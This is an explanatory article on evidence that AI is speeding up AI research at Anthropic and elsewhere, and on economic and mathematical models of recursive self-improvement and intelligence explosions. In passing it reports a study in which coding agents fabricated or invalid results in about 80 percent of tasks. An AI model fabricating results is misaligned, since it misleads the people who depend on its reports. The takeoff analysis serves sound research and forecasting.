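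Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. Cotra argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI hasn't increased to the same degree. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff estimated that their own work was about 12 times as fast.

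That agreement is weaker than it looks, because staff voted with emoji, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra considers values much higher and much lower than ten plausible. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate covers a single change in pace, so it can't show whether each gain in speed will produce another.

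Part of the rise in METR's scores may be a single jump caused by the release of Mythos, which belongs to a new class of Anthropic models above the Opus class. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on LessWrong, fits the data with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper trend. The trend after the jump is only 1.63 times as steep as before, or 1.69 times if the fit allows ten weeks for researchers to benefit from the new model. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached a factor of two only recently, though the error bars are wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

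In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that a one-time jump alone can't explain the scores, since the unreleased models after Mythos Preview kept to the faster trend. He also notes that including these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

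The public evidence supports some acceleration, probably by a factor of more than 1.3, with AI as one of the causes. The claim that AI is the main cause depends much more on METR's judgment. All of this concerns tasks with clear answers, so it doesn't show whether Claude can do research without them.

### Six days on an unpublished question

A test of open-ended research needs a question without a scoring rule, an answer that the agent can't look up, and a judge who knows the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) met these conditions with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question was about the personas of language models and how to control them. The other was how a model for data in tables can detect that new data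 differ from what it has seen before.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate funds for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the paper as reviewers would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

They gave the papers a 2 and a 1. They thought the choice of data and experiments was poor, the conclusions didn't follow and the writing was nearly impossible to understand. One agent, for instance, had concluded that there was no useful signal inside the table model because a few signals there had failed. Before the experiment, 12 of the project's collaborators had given a median estimate of 30 percent for the chance of a "weak accept" or better.

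The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and solved every technical problem but one, though nearly all the collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

The agents went wrong in their judgment between experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the original researchers' early ideas, but the agents rejected them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

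The agents also got feedback from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. Its objections largely matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to start again with a different method. The human experts singled out a few fatal flaws, while the AI reviews mixed these with many minor complaints, and the agents gave every objection similar weight.

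Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems on one of the questions, so the first agent's software probably wasn't the cause. Both models now have stronger successors. Many of the collaborators thought a better model, or better software around it, might improve the results. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers.

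### Where people still supply the feedback

Both the agents that recovered 97 percent of the gap and the agents whose papers failed designed their own experiments. The difference was that people had given the first group a problem with a score. Choosing the problem and finding a measurement that captures it is still mostly human work at Anthropic. The company says its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue, so choosing among them takes more of their time.

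People also decide which results to trust. This can be hard because a well-written paper may describe experiments that never took place. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, cites a study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80 percent of tasks. For the benchmark, scientists specify in advance what a good answer to their question must contain.

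Code review is already partly automated. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change at Anthropic. The company tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. But human review has become a bottleneck as Claude produces more code, and Anthropic expects people to move from writing code to reviewing it. Claude also judges whether its coding sessions succeed, and by that measure its success rate on the most open-ended engineering tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May. A model may be too lenient when it judges work by related models, although Anthropic's staff were also correcting Claude less often.

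Anthropic has two replies to the objection that people still do the most important part of the research. It argues first that great ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. On this view, each researcher could direct far more work than before even if Claude never learned good judgment. Anthropic also argues that judgment may be a skill like any other, which models lack for a while and then acquire.

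METR's findings fit the first reply fairly well, since Anthropic seems to have sped up while people still set the direction. But Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. The second reply may depend on whether AI can judge research reliably enough to train on its own judgments. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected two bad papers, which is encouraging, but they were given no good ones, so they may reject everything. The models in SoundnessBench, by contrast, were too optimistic about weak proposals.

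### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the next few years

OpenAI similarly announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on the model's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution. OpenAI has also published figures on its researchers' AI use. By dprkay's reading of one chart, a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Heavy token use doesn't show how much faster the research went.

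AI generated about half of Google's new code by 2026, according to its parent company, Alphabet. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time is more useful for assessing recursive self-improvement because it measures an effect on the next model, though the figure dates from 2025. Neither company's figures are comparable with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which measures how fast the models themselves improve.

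OpenAI had also warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

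In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. METR found that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though some of Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

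## When the loop would speed itself up

A doubled pace, like the one METR estimated for Anthropic, may be a one-time increase. In a take-off, each gain would also make the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI's capabilities grow by a rising percentage each year without extra researchers or chips. They use "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities would reach infinity by a certain date. Borovykh uses "take-off" to mean only a large gain in what models can do, which requires neither self-sustaining acceleration nor an intelligence explosion.

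### The growth equation

The simplest equation for such growth is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines whether growth speeds up, because each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Type of growth | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 times as long |
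| 0.5 | quadratic | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | exponential | the same |
| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 0.71 times as long |

With r = 1.5, if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. All later doublings would happen within 3.4 years of the start, when the curve reaches a vertical asymptote and A would be infinite. Hardly anyone expects A to become literally infinite, and the equation must stop being accurate before that date.

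Many recent models derive r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 percent. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same researchers achieve a 24 percent lower growth rate after A has doubled.

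Now suppose AI can do research as well as people, and A is its efficiency, the amount of research work it gets out of a chip. With C chips, the number of researchers is L = C · A, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce without a single new chip. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives A the exponent λ + 1 − β, so

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes 3.4 months, and growth reaches its asymptote after 7.7 years. With the same λ and β = 0.9, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last. If the first again takes a year, the tenth takes 6.5 years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration.

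In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord points out that an explosion in the model's A is an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Why cycle time matters

In the growth equation, every improvement helps with research as soon as it appears. Real improvements arrive in steps, when a new model or tool is ready. Ord shows that these steps make a vertical asymptote much harder to reach.

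Suppose capability doubles with each cycle, the first cycle takes six months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The cycles take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which add up to 12, so infinitely many of them fit into a year. If every cycle instead takes six months, capability quadruples each year, which is only exponential growth.

Larger gains per cycle don't change this. If capability starts at 2 and each six-month cycle squares it, it reaches 65,536 after two years and about 4 billion six months later. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date because only finitely many cycles have finished by then.

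Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, there is an asymptote if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

Infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time only if cycle times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Cycles of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (6/n) shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit. Cycles of 6, 1.5, 0.67 months and so on (6/n²) add up to less than ten months, so even a gain of one point per cycle would produce unlimited improvement within that time.

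Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and better pretraining takes months. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the gains will probably run out. Ord finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at first, speed up while AI shortened the cycles, and settle into a much steeper exponential once the cycles could get no shorter. Eventually it would level off. The acceleration would be temporary but could still be dangerous, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

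Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that cycle time sets a limit, using a number much like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows each cycle, by at most a factor of R. With R = 2 and six-month cycles, that is at most a fourfold increase per year. Three-month cycles would raise the limit to sixteenfold.

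In this model, more staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R. A laboratory can therefore improve quickly with R below 1, and progress at a laboratory with R above 1 may not look unusual at first. R can also fall back below 1 as the easier discoveries run out.

Laboratories can also cross the threshold together. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's published work and tools. Neither would sustain the process alone, but their combined R is 1.1.

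### Two days of human judgment

The time people take to give feedback limits how short a cycle can be. In a ten-day cycle, for example, programming, training and testing might take eight days, and people might spend the other two deciding which results to trust and what to try next. If AI makes the eight days' work ten times faster, the cycle takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 days, a 3.6-fold speed-up. Even if that work took no time, the cycle would still take two days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold until AI does the judging too.

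The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. If *h* is the share of the time that stays at its old speed and everything else becomes *s* times faster,

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to AI-assisted work, where the human contribution is the part that doesn't speed up. In the example, people's share of the cycle has risen from 20 to 71 percent. Making the automated work another ten times faster would cut the cycle only from 2.8 days to 2.08, while halving the time people spend on judgment would cut it to 1.8. Anthropic expects this kind of bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

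A laboratory could also make the gain from each cycle much larger, for example by having people choose among the results of a thousand experiments instead of ten. People would still take two days to judge the results. Automating the judgment would remove that delay, but this helps only if the automated judge is good enough.

### What limits an automated loop

Once feedback is automatic, the loop can run only as fast as its slowest remaining step. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider two possible bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the expensive experiments often needed to improve algorithms. They argue that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. For example, AI might find faster ways to train models, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. Ord replies that training time would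 eventually reach a minimum, which would end this kind of acceleration.

More chips won't necessarily shorten a training run, because many of the run's computations need the results of earlier ones (Trammell, 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). A laboratory with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at the same time, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to finish each one sooner.

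Trammell also doubts that λ stays constant. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are ten of them or ten billion. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Only so many researchers can work together usefully at any time, and better tools for coordinating them raise that number.

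If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion comes later, or automation only produces faster exponential growth. Copies of one model can share code and results easily, so the ceiling may jump when AI takes over the research. But the copies share biases too, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

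### Can better thinking replace more chips?

A good researcher may be able to learn from one well-designed experiment what others learn from ten, or may still need to run all ten. Economists measure how easily researchers can replace computing with the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, adding researchers can keep raising research output with a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the chips eventually limit output, however many researchers there are.

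In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One model gave 2.58, which would mean that researchers could easily replace computing. The other gave −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

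The estimates conflict because the models use different prices. The first model uses the price of computing, which fell sharply relative to researchers' pay over the decade, while the companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to it. Spending a larger share on something as it gets cheaper is a sign that it can replace the alternative, so computing and researchers are substitutes in the first model. The second model uses the price of an experiment close in size to the largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than pay. The companies spent a growing share on experiments even as they became more expensive, as one would expect if researchers can't do without them.

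Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The first has somewhat better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that model were right. They also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training in every year. A different constant ratio would give the same result, but a changing one could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Different definitions could partly explain the discrepancy, but it shows how little outsiders know about this ratio.

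The prospects for acceleration depend heavily on this elasticity. If it is above 1, the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, growth with a fixed number of chips can explode only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But in that case human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

AI might loosen the limit by getting more out of small experiments. LM2LM replaced most of about 25,000 training runs with predictions, although its predictor became unreliable without fresh results. A fixed improvement like this wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, but one that kept growing might.

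Better algorithms may also need more chips for training. Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, capability can't exceed 10,000 however good the algorithms become. But the pattern in the evidence has another possible explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year.

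Data can run short as well. Better filtering of pretraining data probably gives a one-time gain, but AI may be able to produce some of the data and environments for later training. Other knowledge has to come from the physical world, where some tests take weeks no matter how fast the AI is. The supply of chips and energy depends on factories, power grids and politics. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

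### What the economic models conclude

Cunningham and colleagues represent AI research as a network of causes and effects. They give each link an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. To measure the strength of a loop, they multiply the elasticities along it, so one weak link can stop the acceleration. Their main condition is

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

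The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5 when capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, so tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. To keep up the pace, research effort would also have to triple over those 7 points, or grow by about 15 percent per point.

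Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9 percent per point. Seven points would then raise research effort to only about 1.9 times its earlier level, short of three times. The true figure is probably lower still, since the staff's labour is only one input to research. This is why Cunningham and colleagues think the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. But 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point has been rising, because recent models help with research far more than early ones did.

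The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

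Even if the loop becomes self-sustaining, it may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed for training, and AI can improve only one of them. If it cuts the computing that process needs by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls by only about half. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without gaining the broader abilities that matter to the economy. But METR writes in its note on the paper that the evidence for any one of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

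Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, expect stronger feedback because they include other industries. Better AI raises economic output, which pays for more research, and progress in one field helps others. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

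World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* also describes a threshold of 13 percent automation for fully explosive growth. That figure assumes that slow progress on tasks only people can do never holds back the rest. The article considers such bottlenecks important, but argues that AI can overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Ord's objection applies here too, since a real economy can't compound its gains instantly.

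Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, agrees that automation must keep spreading but adds that AI must also do more work per chip, because otherwise a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates how many doublings of progress one doubling of research effort brings. Both numbers must exceed 1 for the loop to speed itself up.

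For efficiency, the number is only 1.07, which is the annual growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff (0.86), both in logarithms. This ratio plays the same role as λ/β in Jones's equation, which was 1.5 and 0.67 in the two worked cases. Other researchers' estimates range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

Tadepalli derives the number for capability, 3.45, from the length of the tasks AI can complete, which has recently doubled about every 131 days. Each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people, though Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of the growth in task length to better software.

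Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so the limit that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure could still prevent an explosion.

The result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. They ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks what happens if past trends continue until AI does nearly all the research. Growth could therefore slow for a while and accelerate later.

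The largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's model is how fast AI becomes more efficient. In the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, none led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest growth. Published estimates of this growth differ by a factor of ten, and the AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow the range.
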